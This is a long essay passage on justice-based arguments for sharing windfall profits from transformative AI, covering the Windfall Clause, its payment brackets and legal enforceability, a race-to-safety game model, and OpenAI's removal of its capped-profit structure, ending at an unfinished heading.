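# Justice-based arguments for sharing windfall profits from transformative AI

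## Who could have a claim on very large AI profits

The debate over windfall profits from transformative AI is about what a company would owe the rest of the world if AI made it richer than any company has ever been. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Windfall profits are annual profits large enough to state as a share of gross world product, the total value of what the world produces in a year. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggested a rough threshold of 1%. World output is above $100 trillion a year, so the threshold is more than $1 trillion in profit, which no company has ever made in a year. Some people who want companies to share such profits consider sharing generous, while others think the rest of the world would be entitled to a share.

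Suppose an AI company's profits in one year, after wages and taxes, equal 2% of gross world product. A nurse in Malawi who has never bought its product or worked for it asks for a share. The directors reply that they have broken no law and owe her nothing, though they may choose to give her something. She needs a ground, meaning a fact that gives her a claim. Perhaps the company once promised to share its profits, trained its models on the writing of people like her, or exposed her to a danger she never agreed to. Or perhaps she needs no such link, and it is enough that she is human and the company's fortune is largely luck. These grounds differ in strength, and they do not all support the same amount or the same recipient.

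### Why profits might concentrate

All this assumes that the gains will be concentrated among a few people or companies, which is a forecast. O'Keefe and colleagues considered windfall profits unlikely but not implausible, and gave three reasons to take the forecast seriously.

One reason is that owners may come to take a larger share of what companies earn. A company's income is divided between workers, who receive wages, and the owners of capital. Whether AI shifts the balance depends on the elasticity of substitution between human and automated work, which measures how readily producers swap one for the other as their relative cost changes. If it is below 1, people and machines complement each other, and wages rise even as automation spreads. If it is above 1, employers can move away from human work, and the wage share of income falls. Since a small part of the population owns most capital,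 a falling wage share would widen inequality. But it would enrich shareholders in general, and does not explain why a single company should make 2% of world output.

Economies of scale might explain that. Training a leading model is expensive but serving one more customer costs little, so the largest seller has the lowest average cost. Digital markets with this cost structure tend to end up with one or a few firms. Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author of the 2020 report, said in a 2019 talk that a few dominant sellers can keep prices high, so money that customers would have saved goes to shareholders.

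Large firms also benefit if an AI system can apply what it learned in one field to another, because a company then gains by keeping many kinds of data and tasks together, and a firm that works across the economy has an edge over one that works in a single industry. In 2020 this was partly a guess about where research would go. O'Keefe and colleagues allowed that if skills proved hard to transfer, AI might produce a separate monopoly in each industry rather than one giant firm across all of them. The general-purpose models that OpenAI and Anthropic now sell make that outcome look less likely. Two other developments they raised would still weaken the largest firms: models may come to need less data, and privacy law may stop companies from pooling it. In the talk, O'Keefe declined to predict what AI would do to the economy, since earlier forecasts that technology would destroy the value of human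 work had repeatedly failed.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn now

Neither of the two best-known AI developers is close to making windfall profits. According to investor documents summarised in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss (one that leaves out some costs) of $10.9 billion. It lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 the quarter before. According to the stock market filing reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the same quarter and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The revenue figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners and OpenAI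 counts only its own share of some such sales.

At the level of its last quarter, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year. Even if all of that were profit, it would be less than 0.07% of world output. The forecast remains plausible because revenue is growing quickly. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion a year earlier, and it grew by about 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Seven more quarters of growth at that rate would bring it to roughly $1 trillion a year. But that figure is revenue, not profit, and growth had already slowed from 144% the quarter before.

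Developers may also not keep the money. Nolan notes that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters, and OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively. Competition normally passes gains to customers in this way, and the price cuts are evidence against a comfortable oligopoly, at least for now. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. If AI does produce a windfall, a good part of it could go to chip makers and data centre owners, and a scheme that covered only AI developers would miss that part.

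Investors are betting on large profits. Anthropic's listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). But a company that reliably made $1 trillion a year would be worth about $20 trillion at twenty times earnings, so today's prices suggest that investors think a windfall of that size is either improbable or a long way off.

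The accounts also show how much a company's profit depends on the definition used. In the third quarter Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 15%, or about $2.5 billion of profit. It also had the operating loss of $567 million, which included stock-based pay and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, and a net loss of $23.3 billion, most of it an accounting charge on convertible notes that had risen in value. O'Keefe and colleagues defined profits as income before income taxes. Anyone who promises or legislates a share of profits for outsiders has to choose among such measures, and the company will know its accounts better than the claimants do.

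### Justice and beneficence

Someone with a claim of justice is entitled to have it met, and refusing it wrongs them. Beneficence is the duty or virtue of helping others, and it usually leaves the giver free to choose whom to help and how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* starts from the Roman law formula that justice means giving each person their due, and contrasts demanding justice with begging for charity. In the case of the nurse and the company, the difference shows in three ways.

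If an AI company owes someone a share of its profits and refuses to pay, it wrongs that person in particular, and she can complain on her own behalf. People may think less of a company that is merely ungenerous, but it has not kept anything that belongs to someone else.

A company that owes a share of its profits as a matter of justice cannot choose to spend it on a hospital in its home city, or to give half as much next year, as a donor could. Philosophers often make the stronger claim that duties of justice are "perfect", meaning that it is always clear who owes what to whom. Gilabert rejects this claim in *Justice and Beneficence*, and there is good reason to follow him in the case of AI profits, since nobody could say today exactly what the nurse should get. But the company still isn't entitled to decide the amount, just as taxpayers aren't entitled to set their own rate when a tax law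 is unclear.

Enforcing a claim of justice may be justified, so a court or a tax authority may make the company pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats enforceability as typical of justice but not part of its definition, because there are exceptions in both directions. Parents ought to be fair when giving their children presents, yet no one may force them to be. In an extreme emergency, it may be right to force people to do more than justice requires. Gilabert argues that duties of justice are enforceable on the face of it, but that actual enforcement must also help secure what is due, be feasible and not impose unreasonable burdens. If a company with trillions of dollars became too powerful for any court, the nurse's claim would be harder to enforce, but it would still be a claim of justice.

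Philosophers disagree about how to distinguish duties of justice from duties of beneficence. Gilabert lists seven ways to do it and finds no consensus on any of them. On one of these views, duties of justice are all negative, meaning duties not to deprive others of things, and every duty to provide something belongs to beneficence. The nurse would then have no claim unless the company had taken something from her, harmed her or broken a promise. Gilabert replies that this is a libertarian theory of justice, which its supporters have to defend like any other and can't establish by definition. That seems right, though libertarians may still be able to defend it.

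The label also matters because, on a common view that Gilabert shares, justice logically comes before beneficence. Justice settles what belongs to whom, and beneficence concerns what people then do with what is theirs. Calling the company generous for sharing therefore assumes that the whole 2% of world output was its own to begin with, which the nurse disputes.

The company has a good reply that also appeals to justice. People have a claim to what existing law has led them to expect, and its shareholders invested under rules that let them keep what was left after tax. Friedrich Hayek held that justice consists only in following such rules of conduct, and that the idea of a just distribution across a whole society is meaningless. John Rawls thought that economic institutions should work to the greatest benefit of the worst off, but he too wanted them to honour entitlements earned under publicly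 announced rules, without sudden interference. If these expectations matter but do not settle the question, a rule that investors knew about when they invested is much easier to defend than one that a government introduces after the profits have arrived.

The company could also try to avoid sharing its profits by appealing to David Hume, who thought that nobody would have come up with justice if everyone had all they could want. Some people expect AI to bring about something like this abundance. When asked what would make the whole project pointless, O'Keefe conceded that money might matter little in an economy without scarcity. But as long as a company answers to its shareholders, they will want to benefit in some form, and there will be something to divide. Hume's condition also isn't met if the shareholders have everything they want but the nurse does not.

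### Profits, control and access

Someone who asks for a share in AI might want money, a say in how a company builds and uses its systems, or access to the systems. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and they distinguish this from any right to help govern it. Their two opening examples are about access. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in seventeenth-century London, invented obstetric forceps and hid them for more than three generations, while women and infants died in births that the instrument might have made safe. Volvo, whose engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, let every other car maker use the design without royalties. Drivers everywhere gained, although Volvo had no licensing profits to share because it had given up the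 chance to make them.

Access and profit are thus partly alternatives, because the more freely a company gives away its technology, the less of a windfall there will be to divide. Control can be separate from both. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of stock that lets an independent trust elect a majority of the board but carries no right to profits. Another class has the same economic rights as ordinary shares but generally no vote. According to the same document, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of those its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors who took that duty seriously might well decide to share a windfall, but the duty doesn't specify an amount or recipients.

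This section is about claims on profits. It discusses control only where control affects whether anyone gets paid, since people with a claim to money but no vote depend on those in charge to keep paying it.

### Four questions about any claim

Anyone who says that justice requires a company to share its AI profits has to answer four questions:

- On what ground does the claim rest?
- Who owes the money?
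- To whom do they owe it?
- How can anyone make them pay?

The ground of a claim affects who should pay and how much. If the nurse's complaint is that the company wrongly harmed her or took something from her, she is asking for corrective justice, which holds between a wrongdoer and a victim. The company must then compensate her for her loss, whatever its profits. If she says that the world's income is unfairly divided, she is asking for distributive justice, which concerns everyone's shares at once. It is then not obvious that this company should pay, rather than all rich people and firms through their taxes.

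It is hardest to say who owes a share of the profits when nobody has misbehaved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that an outcome can be unjust only if some agent could have changed it, and reports ongoing disagreement about cases in which everyone followed the accepted rules and the result was still bad. Iris Marion Young called this structural injustice. David Estlund objects that a complaint of injustice makes sense only against someone who is to blame. An AI windfall could easily lead to a bad result without anyone breaking the rules. If Young is right, people may then have a complaint even though nobody is to blame, and some institution has to decide who pays.

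Some philosophers think duties of justice hold only among people who already share something, such as a state or a system of economic cooperation. Others, including Gilabert, think some of these duties hold between any two human beings. The grounds for a claim also differ in how many people they cover. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh observe that an argument from human rights and basic needs is strong for the very poor but no longer applies once those needs are met, so it could not by itself justify an equal payment to everyone. Sharing may be enforced through a contract, a statute, a treaty or share ownership, but sometimes it depends only on the giver's conscience.

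### From the common good principle to public shares

The modern discussion goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that would far exceed human abilities. Bostrom proposed the common good principle, which holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Stating the principle early would give it more time to take hold. Bostrom thought the principle allowed private gain. A firm could pay its shareholders as usual up to some very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and distribute only the excess to all of humanity, evenly or by some other ethical standard.

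The principle clearly specifies who should benefit but little else, so a company could accept it as a description of good conduct without admitting that anyone would have grounds to complain if the company fell short. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe presented the Windfall Clause as a way to serve the principle by making sharing legally binding on firms that signed up in advance. O'Keefe deliberately left open what justifies sharing. The talk's goal was the best possible distribution of the gains, and O'Keefe left it to moral philosophers to determine what that would be. Bostrom's later paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, considers taxation as another route. Governments could, for instance, add ten percentage points to the tax rate on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion.

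In 2026, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh returned to the missing justification. They offer five arguments, based on human rights, beneficence, the accident of where people are born, humanity's collectively built knowledge, and the justice of the global economy. They say that no single argument is decisive, and they rely on the five together. However, if beneficence leaves the giver a choice, that argument can show that sharing would do a great deal of good without showing that anyone is entitled to a share, so the claim has to rest on the other four. By then there were also proposals for public wealth funds that would own shares in AI companies, so that the public would receive part of the profits as an owner instead of having to ask the owners for it.

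## The Windfall Clause, a promise made before the profits exist

A company that owes outsiders nothing can take on an obligation to them by making a promise. The Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues set out in their 2020 report, is a contract in which an AI company agrees to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Bostrom had suggested the idea in *Superintelligence*, but without a payment formula, a cost estimate or an analysis of whether courts would uphold it.

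The contract is between a company that builds or uses AI capable of earning windfall profits and a distributor, a body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three kinds of distributor without choosing among them: a fund whose experts make grants to the most cost-effective welfare projects, a group of teams that apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, and a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. In a shorter conference paper, they add that the money should benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to any harm from the AI that earned it.

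A company might sign because it pays almost nothing unless it becomes richer than any company in history, while the benefits start on the day it signs. Customers may think better of it, and researchers who want a responsible employer may join for less money. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one, though a single promise would presumably lower wages by only a fraction of that. Governments may also be slower to tax or seize a company that has already committed to sharing, and if one country did nationalise it, the other countries expecting money would object. This last benefit could be the largest, because if AI produced both mass unemployment and a trillion-dollar profit, the company could hardly expect to keep everything. It should therefore compare the Clause with the taxes or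 expropriation it would otherwise face.

The 2020 report also describes what can happen when a company hasn't promised in advance to share its profits. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from mining uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits. The people of the colony had no contract under which they could claim a share.

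### The payment formula

Payments under the Clause depend on a company's annual profit before income tax, as a share of gross world product. O’Keefe and colleagues offered these brackets as an illustration:

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Portion of the profit within the bracket that the company gives away |
| --- | --- |
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
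| 10% to 100% | 50% |

The rates are marginal, as in an income tax, so each applies only to the profit inside its own bracket. The report's main example is a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, in 2010 dollars, when the OECD expected world output to be $268 trillion. The company gives:

- nothing on its first $268 billion, which is 0.1% of world output;
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion;
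- 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the profit.

Only the marginal rate jumps, so a company always keeps more by earning more. Tying the brackets to world output keeps general economic growth from turning ordinary profits into windfalls. The 1% rate is close to what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. Its main purpose is to give both sides practice while the sums are small. A company that has paid for years will struggle to argue later that it never meant the contract seriously, and the distributor will have learned to handle money. The 20% rate is slightly below the average corporate tax rate, so a company deep in the third bracket would face something like a second corporate tax. The top bracket is almost hypothetical, because at a profit margin of 20%, a company with profits of 10% of world output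 would take in half of all the revenue in the world.

O'Keefe and colleagues described the formula as a proof of concept and listed other designs. A company could pay according to its market value, which is harder to understate than its profit. However, it might owe money in a year when it made a loss. It could also give shares instead of cash, or cap what each investor may receive, as OpenAI had recently done.

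### What Nvidia and Alphabet would owe

In 2020, Saudi Aramco was the only company in the second bracket. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, had a profit equal to about 0.06% of world output that year. Since then, the AI boom has pushed up profits at the chip maker Nvidia and at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia had an operating income of $130.4 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2026, and a net income after tax of $120.1 billion. Alphabet had an operating income of $129 billion in 2025 and a net income of $132.2 billion, according to Verdict.

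World output in 2025 was roughly $117 trillion at market exchange rates, so the 0.1% threshold was about $117 billion. Nvidia's and Alphabet's profits exceeded it even after tax, and the Clause counts profit before tax. But both companies are barely into the second bracket. Nvidia would owe 1% of about $13 billion, or some $130 million, if measured by operating income, and Alphabet would owe at least $150 million. Each payment would be about a thousandth of the company's profit.

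The result depends on how the contract measures world output. Under purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, world output would be around $200 trillion and neither company would owe anything. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested using estimates from a body such as the World Bank, but the World Bank publishes both measures, so the contract would have to name one.

Nvidia will probably move further into the bracket. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, up 106% from a year earlier. A full year at that level would yield about $230 billion in operating income if the operating margin stayed at last year's 60%. Nvidia would then owe a little over $1 billion and still be about a fifth of the way to the 1% threshold. A clause written for AI developers might also not cover Nvidia at all, since most of its revenue comes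 from selling hardware to those developers.

### What the promise costs on the day of signing

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated what signing in 2019 would have cost a company with a 1% chance of reaching the windfall in the 2060 example. They assumed that the company would owe $488.12 billion a year forever, starting in 2060, if it reached the windfall, and nothing if it didn't. They discounted future payments at 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software firms.

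If *p* is the chance of success and *d* is the factor by which a payment loses value with each year of delay, the expected present cost is:

*p* × $488.12 billion × *d*⁴¹ / (1 − *d*)

The exponent is 41 because 2060 is 41 years after 2019. O'Keefe and colleagues set *d* at 0.9, which makes the stream of payments worth $64.9 billion and the expected cost, 1% of that, $649 million. But multiplying by 0.9 each year amounts to a discount rate of 11.1%, while the standard factor for a 10% rate is 1/1.1, or about 0.909. The difference compounds over 41 years, so using the standard factor raises the value of the stream to $107.9 billion and the expected cost to about $1.08 billion.

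The report compared its figure with the $414 million, in 2010 dollars, that the drug company Gilead Sciences gave away in 2015, more than any other company that year. The report's figure was about 1.6 times that amount, and the corrected cost of $1.08 billion is 2.6 times that amount. But Gilead gave its money in a single year, while the $1.08 billion is the value today of everything the signatory might ever pay. A large technology company could afford that for the sake of its reputation.

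The estimate is much more sensitive to its other inputs. At a 5% discount rate, the same promise costs $13.9 billion. The table below holds the discount rate at 10% and the annual payment constant, and varies the chance of a windfall and how soon it arrives.

| Chance of a windfall | Payments start in 41 years | Payments start in 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $1.08 billion | $20.7 billion |
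| 10% | $10.8 billion | $207 billion |
| 50% | $53.9 billion | $1.04 trillion |

The cost rises in proportion to the chance of a windfall, and it doubles for roughly every seven years sooner the windfall arrives. For a company with a 10% chance of a windfall within ten years, the cost would be $207 billion in 2010 dollars. That is at least a sixth of OpenAI's current valuation, and more after adjusting for inflation.

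The same company would also be worth far more because of its better prospects. In the example, the signatory gives up just under 10% of the windfall, however likely the windfall is. But as a windfall becomes more likely, the chance of one makes up more of the company's current value. For the average technology company in 2019, that portion was very small, so 10% of it was negligible. If investors are paying mainly for a share of transformative AI, that portion could be most of the share price.

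O'Keefe and colleagues concluded that the project was urgent, because a company with a clear prospect of a windfall would be less willing to sign. They also noted that a signature is, if anything, evidence that managers do not expect a windfall soon, since their duty to shareholders would otherwise make them hesitate. This is a serious weakness, because it means the companies most willing to sign are the least likely to pay.

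### Whether directors may give the money away

Company directors manage other people's money, so a shareholder could object that they had no right to sign the clause. In answering this objection, O'Keefe and colleagues relied mainly on the law of Delaware, where more major American companies are incorporated than in any other state.

Delaware lets companies give to charity if the directors act in the company's interest. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to directors on what that interest is, and they accept benefits as vague as goodwill. Courts also ask whether a gift is reasonable in size, using as a guide the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, which is 10% of taxable income. In the one Delaware case on this point, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the parties disagreed about whether a gift to a museum came to 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%. The court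 approved the gift without deciding which figure was right.

Under the illustrative brackets, a signatory would pay more than 10% of its profit once that profit passed about 1.9% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the Clause by its expected cost on the day of signing, not by how much the signatory might eventually pay. They compare the Clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that turned out to be worth more than $5.3 billion before tax in 2012 and 2013. That would be absurd pay for running a company valued at $100 million earlier in 2005, but the options were worth little when the board granted them, and boards may obviously pay executives this way.

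The argument works well for a company with a remote chance of a windfall, but less well for the company in the table with a 10% chance within ten years. Its directors would have to show that the goodwill gained was worth $207 billion. The legal case therefore weakens as the windfall approaches, and so does the willingness to sign. Anthropic's directors might find the commitment easier to justify because they already have a duty to the public.

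Once a company has signed, the law mostly favours the recipients. A shareholder who thinks the directors breached their duty generally has three years from the signing to sue. In *Kahn v. Seaboard Corp.*, a shareholder argued that each payment under an improper contract was a new wrong, which would have kept the time limit from running out. The court disagreed, holding that the alleged wrong was making the contract and that the later payments were simply debts. A shareholder who first noticed the Clause when trillions in profits arrived would therefore probably be too late. Even a shareholder who sued in time might fail to stop the payments, because Delaware courts are reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of an innocent third party, in this case the distributor.

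The company might argue that a promise to give money away is not a contract, because it received nothing in exchange. The simplest solution is to give the distributor something to do in return, such as publicising the company's gifts. American law is also unusually favourable to charitable pledges. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a pledge to a charity binds the donor even without proof that anyone relied on it. California and New York require that somebody acted on the pledge, but setting up a distributor ought to be enough.

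### How a signatory might avoid paying

A company that owed $488 billion a year would gain from avoiding the debt as long as it spent less than that each year on lawyers and other means of doing so.

A company that signs the clause could book its profits in a subsidiary that hasn't signed, as multinationals do to save tax. This is probably the easiest problem to solve. The contract can bind the parent company and include the profits of everything the parent owns, in any country. American companies have been able to postpone tax by leaving profits abroad, but a private contract need not allow the same delay.

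If the Clause is binding, the company could not avoid it by paying all the profit to shareholders as dividends before the Clause payment falls due, either. A Delaware company may pay dividends only out of its surplus, meaning what remains after its liabilities, and the debt to the distributor is one of those liabilities. If the promise were only a public statement of intent, the company would owe no such debt and could pay all the profit to shareholders.

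The company could also sell the AI to a buyer who had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so a company that sold the technology for its full value would owe the distributor as much as before. If it sold for less, it would be cheating its shareholders. The reply assumes that the buyer pays full value, that the money goes to the company, and that everyone knows by then what the technology is worth. If the company sells before the windfall is obvious, the price might be a few tens of billions, which falls in the 0% bracket.

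Finally, a company with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and it might bribe or threaten the people meant to enforce the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with wide jurisdiction and a good record of enforcement, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, giving the distributor shares, and giving it access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. They concede that none of this would be enough if the rule of law broke down. A national tax authority would have the same problem, though it would have the support of the police.

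### What a court would order

In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, John Bridge, then a law student, argues that even if the distributor sued and won, in many cases an English court would award too little for the threat of a lawsuit to matter.

The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, which should put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. But English courts compensate only for losses that both sides could have seen as "not unlikely" when they made the contract. When a loss depends on uncertain events, the court estimates the chances and awards nothing if they amount to "remote speculation". If the company breaks the contract a year before its profits rise sharply, the distributor must persuade a judge that a business with ordinary profits is about to earn more than 1% of world output, and the best evidence is in the company's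 own files. The company can argue in its defence that a windfall was very unlikely, which is also why signing had a low expected cost.

The court could instead order the company to do what it promised, a remedy known as specific performance. Bridge sees three obstacles. English courts do not grant it to a party that gave nothing in return for the promise. They may refuse it when they think damages are adequate, which is likely for a promise to pay money. And they will not force a company to break a contract with a third party that acted in good faith, such as a buyer of the technology.

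Bridge's most worrying case combines these obstacles with the sale of assets. A large shareholder in a signatory privately believes that one of its business units has an 80% chance of triggering the Clause soon, and nobody else has noticed. The shareholder gets the signatory to sell the unit to a company that has not signed the Clause, in exchange for shares in the buyer. The signatory then gives those shares to its own shareholders as a dividend, so they hold their stake in any future windfall through the buyer, and the signatory never earns it. To undo the sale, the distributor would have to prove what the unit was worth on the day of the sale, that the signatory knew or should have known this, and that the buyer acted in bad faith. The reply by O'Keefe and colleagues about sale prices fails here, because the price was fair given what outsiders knew.

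A company about to earn a windfall can therefore either keep the contract and pay about 10% of its later profits, or break it and risk having to pay the same amount plus legal fees. If only money mattered, it should break the contract unless it were nearly certain to lose in court. Economists call this efficient breach. Bridge acknowledges leaving out the company's reputation and the consciences of its staff, which might well change the decision in practice.

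Bridge also proposes fixes. A panel of experts could set the damages instead of a judge, though the company would push for sceptics on the panel. The contract could state that both sides regard a windfall as a realistic prospect, but a court might strike that out as a penalty, since it would make the company liable for billions over something that might never happen. The most promising idea is for the company to pledge a special class of shares that nobody can buy on the market. English courts treat such shares as unique, so they are more likely to order the company to hand them over.

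The objection concerns English law, and Bridge asks for a barrister's opinion before anyone relies on it. It mostly applies to a company that breaks the contract before the profits arrive, because a judge would have no reason to call a trillion dollars of audited profits speculative. But American law may not be much safer. O'Keefe and colleagues showed in detail why a shareholder could not easily stop a company that wanted to pay. They said much less about what a court would award if the company refused, and the *Restatement* rule that makes pledges binding also lets the court limit the remedy "as justice requires".

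### Innovation and competition

A company that must give away part of its largest possible profits has slightly less reason to pursue them. O'Keefe and colleagues did not think this would slow innovation much, because very unlikely profits carry little weight in current decisions and the company keeps half of every extra dollar even in the top bracket. They also questioned whether more innovation is always better when the public bears some of the danger. Their point about unlikely profits is much weaker now, because the leading developers raise money on the chance of enormous profits. Their point about how much the company keeps still holds, since an investor who would fund a company for the whole of a $5 trillion annual profit would very probably fund it for nine-tenths.

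Competition for investors is a harder problem. Suppose two equally good companies are raising money and only one has signed. Investors would get more from the other, so the signatory would have to offer better terms or grow more slowly, and a less generous rival would be more likely to win. O'Keefe and colleagues called this a valid concern. Their tentative solution is to pay the distributor in shares and let the company sell new investors a superior class, with first claim on the windfall. The company could then raise money on normal terms, but each sale of these shares would put more claims ahead of the distributor's. This is a more serious problem than it might have seemed in 2020, because a developer that keeps raising money on the scale of Anthropic's listing could leave the distributor with very little. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that the Clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably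 created perverse incentives.

If every competitor signed, none would be at a disadvantage. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) used game theory to study that situation in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and found that companies might want to sign for their own protection. They started from an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which companies race to build transformative AI. Each company has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a company's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that the world avoids a disaster.

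If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a company minds losing to a rival. At 0 it doesn't mind at all, and at 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. If all companies know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next company by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose more safety, the second company would have an incentive to overtake it.

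Now let the winner give away a share τ of the prize. Companies may like the donation less than having the money, and a second number, *k*, measures how much less. At 0 a company values the donation as much as winning, and at 1 it finds the donation as bad as disaster. The race then proceeds as if enmity had fallen to:

*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*k*)

Losing is less bad when part of the prize goes to causes that the loser also values. If the companies in the example pledge half the prize and *k* is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72, and the chance of disaster drops from 60% to 28%. Although the leader gives away half its winnings, its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 because it is much more likely to have any winnings.

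If companies pledge the whole prize, they have no reason to race, and safety is complete. Bova and colleagues found that even this pledge benefits two companies with moderate rivalry that do not yet know who will lead, as long as *k* is no more than about 0.4. Companies gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous, whether because of more competitors, greater enmity or a narrower spread of capabilities. Companies that learn who is ahead usually still prefer the contract to having none, and the researchers conclude that an early signature is credible.

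The Clause that O'Keefe and colleagues drafted is much weaker than the ones that work well in the model. In their $5 trillion example, the company gives away about a tenth of its profit. With τ at 0.1 and everything else unchanged, the chance of disaster falls only from 60% to 56%. The leader still gains slightly, but a Clause this weak would not make a dangerous race safe.

The credibility result also has an exception for the company that seems most likely to earn a windfall. A leader so far ahead that it would choose full safety anyway gains nothing from the contract and would prefer to be rid of it. Another problem is that companies in the model decide whether to stay in the contract before the race ends, and the winner then pays as agreed. A real winner would already have benefited from a safer race and would gain nothing more by paying, except perhaps a better reputation. Bova and colleagues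 acknowledge this problem and reply that companies with so much to gain will look for ways to bind themselves. Perhaps they will, but Bridge's objection is that the law may not give them a way to do so.

The authors also assume that a disaster harms all companies equally, that no company can earn a windfall without risking a disaster, and that the contract takes effect only once every competitor has signed. The last condition keeps signatories from losing out to companies that don't sign, but it also lets a single company block the contract by refusing.

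### What a signature would create

No company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause, though *Democratising AI* (2023) called it a middle-ground approach for a future in which taxes might not be enough. O'Keefe and colleagues still present it as a policy proposal on their institute's website, and the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* entry, last edited in May 2025, lists several years of commentary but no signatory. A secret signature is unlikely, since most of the benefits of signing depend on people knowing about it.

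Suppose the company in the Malawian nurse's case had signed the Windfall Clause. Its shareholders could no longer object that sharing upset their expectations, because anyone who bought shares after the signing would have known that part of any windfall belonged to others. Earlier shareholders could have challenged the contract while the amount at stake was still small. Refusing to pay would then be clearly unjust, whatever one believes about global equality.

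The company would owe the money to the distributor, however, because it made its promise to the distributor, and the nurse is not a party to the contract. Whether she could complain in her own name would depend on how the drafters had set up the distributor. If it were a worldwide trust with her as a beneficiary, she could hold the trustees to their duties. If it were a grant-making fund, she could at most hope that it chose a project near her, unless the contract gave people like her a right to challenge its spending. Some of the company's employees might have a better complaint than she does, if they had accepted lower pay because of the promise.

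A promise also binds only the company that makes it, and only for the amount it names. If the nurse's claim rests on the contract alone, a rival that earned as much but didn't sign owes her nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues describe signing as "supererogatory", meaning good but beyond what duty requires. Yet they write that the public has paid for basic research, engineers' education and much of the infrastructure behind AI, and that it seems appropriate for the public to recoup some of that investment.

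An older kind of windfall clause, one of the precedents in the 2020 report, helps to separate these views of what the contract does. When American local governments subsidise a sports arena, they sometimes require the owner of the home team to share the gains if the team later sells for a windfall price. The taxpayers have already put in their money, and the clause settles what they get back. If the public has contributed to AI in a similar way, a company could owe it a return without having signed anything, and a Windfall Clause would only fix the amount. But that debt would have to arise from the public's contribution, and a company's willingness to promise money is not evidence that it already owes any.

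## OpenAI's cap on investor returns and its removal

OpenAI's ownership structure used to include something close to a windfall clause. From 2019, investors could earn only a limited multiple of their investment, and anything above that belonged to a charity set up to benefit humanity. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. No other leading AI company has made such a commitment and then withdrawn it, so the case is good evidence of how long a promise to share profits lasts once a windfall starts to look possible, and of who can object when it ends.

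### A charity with a company inside it

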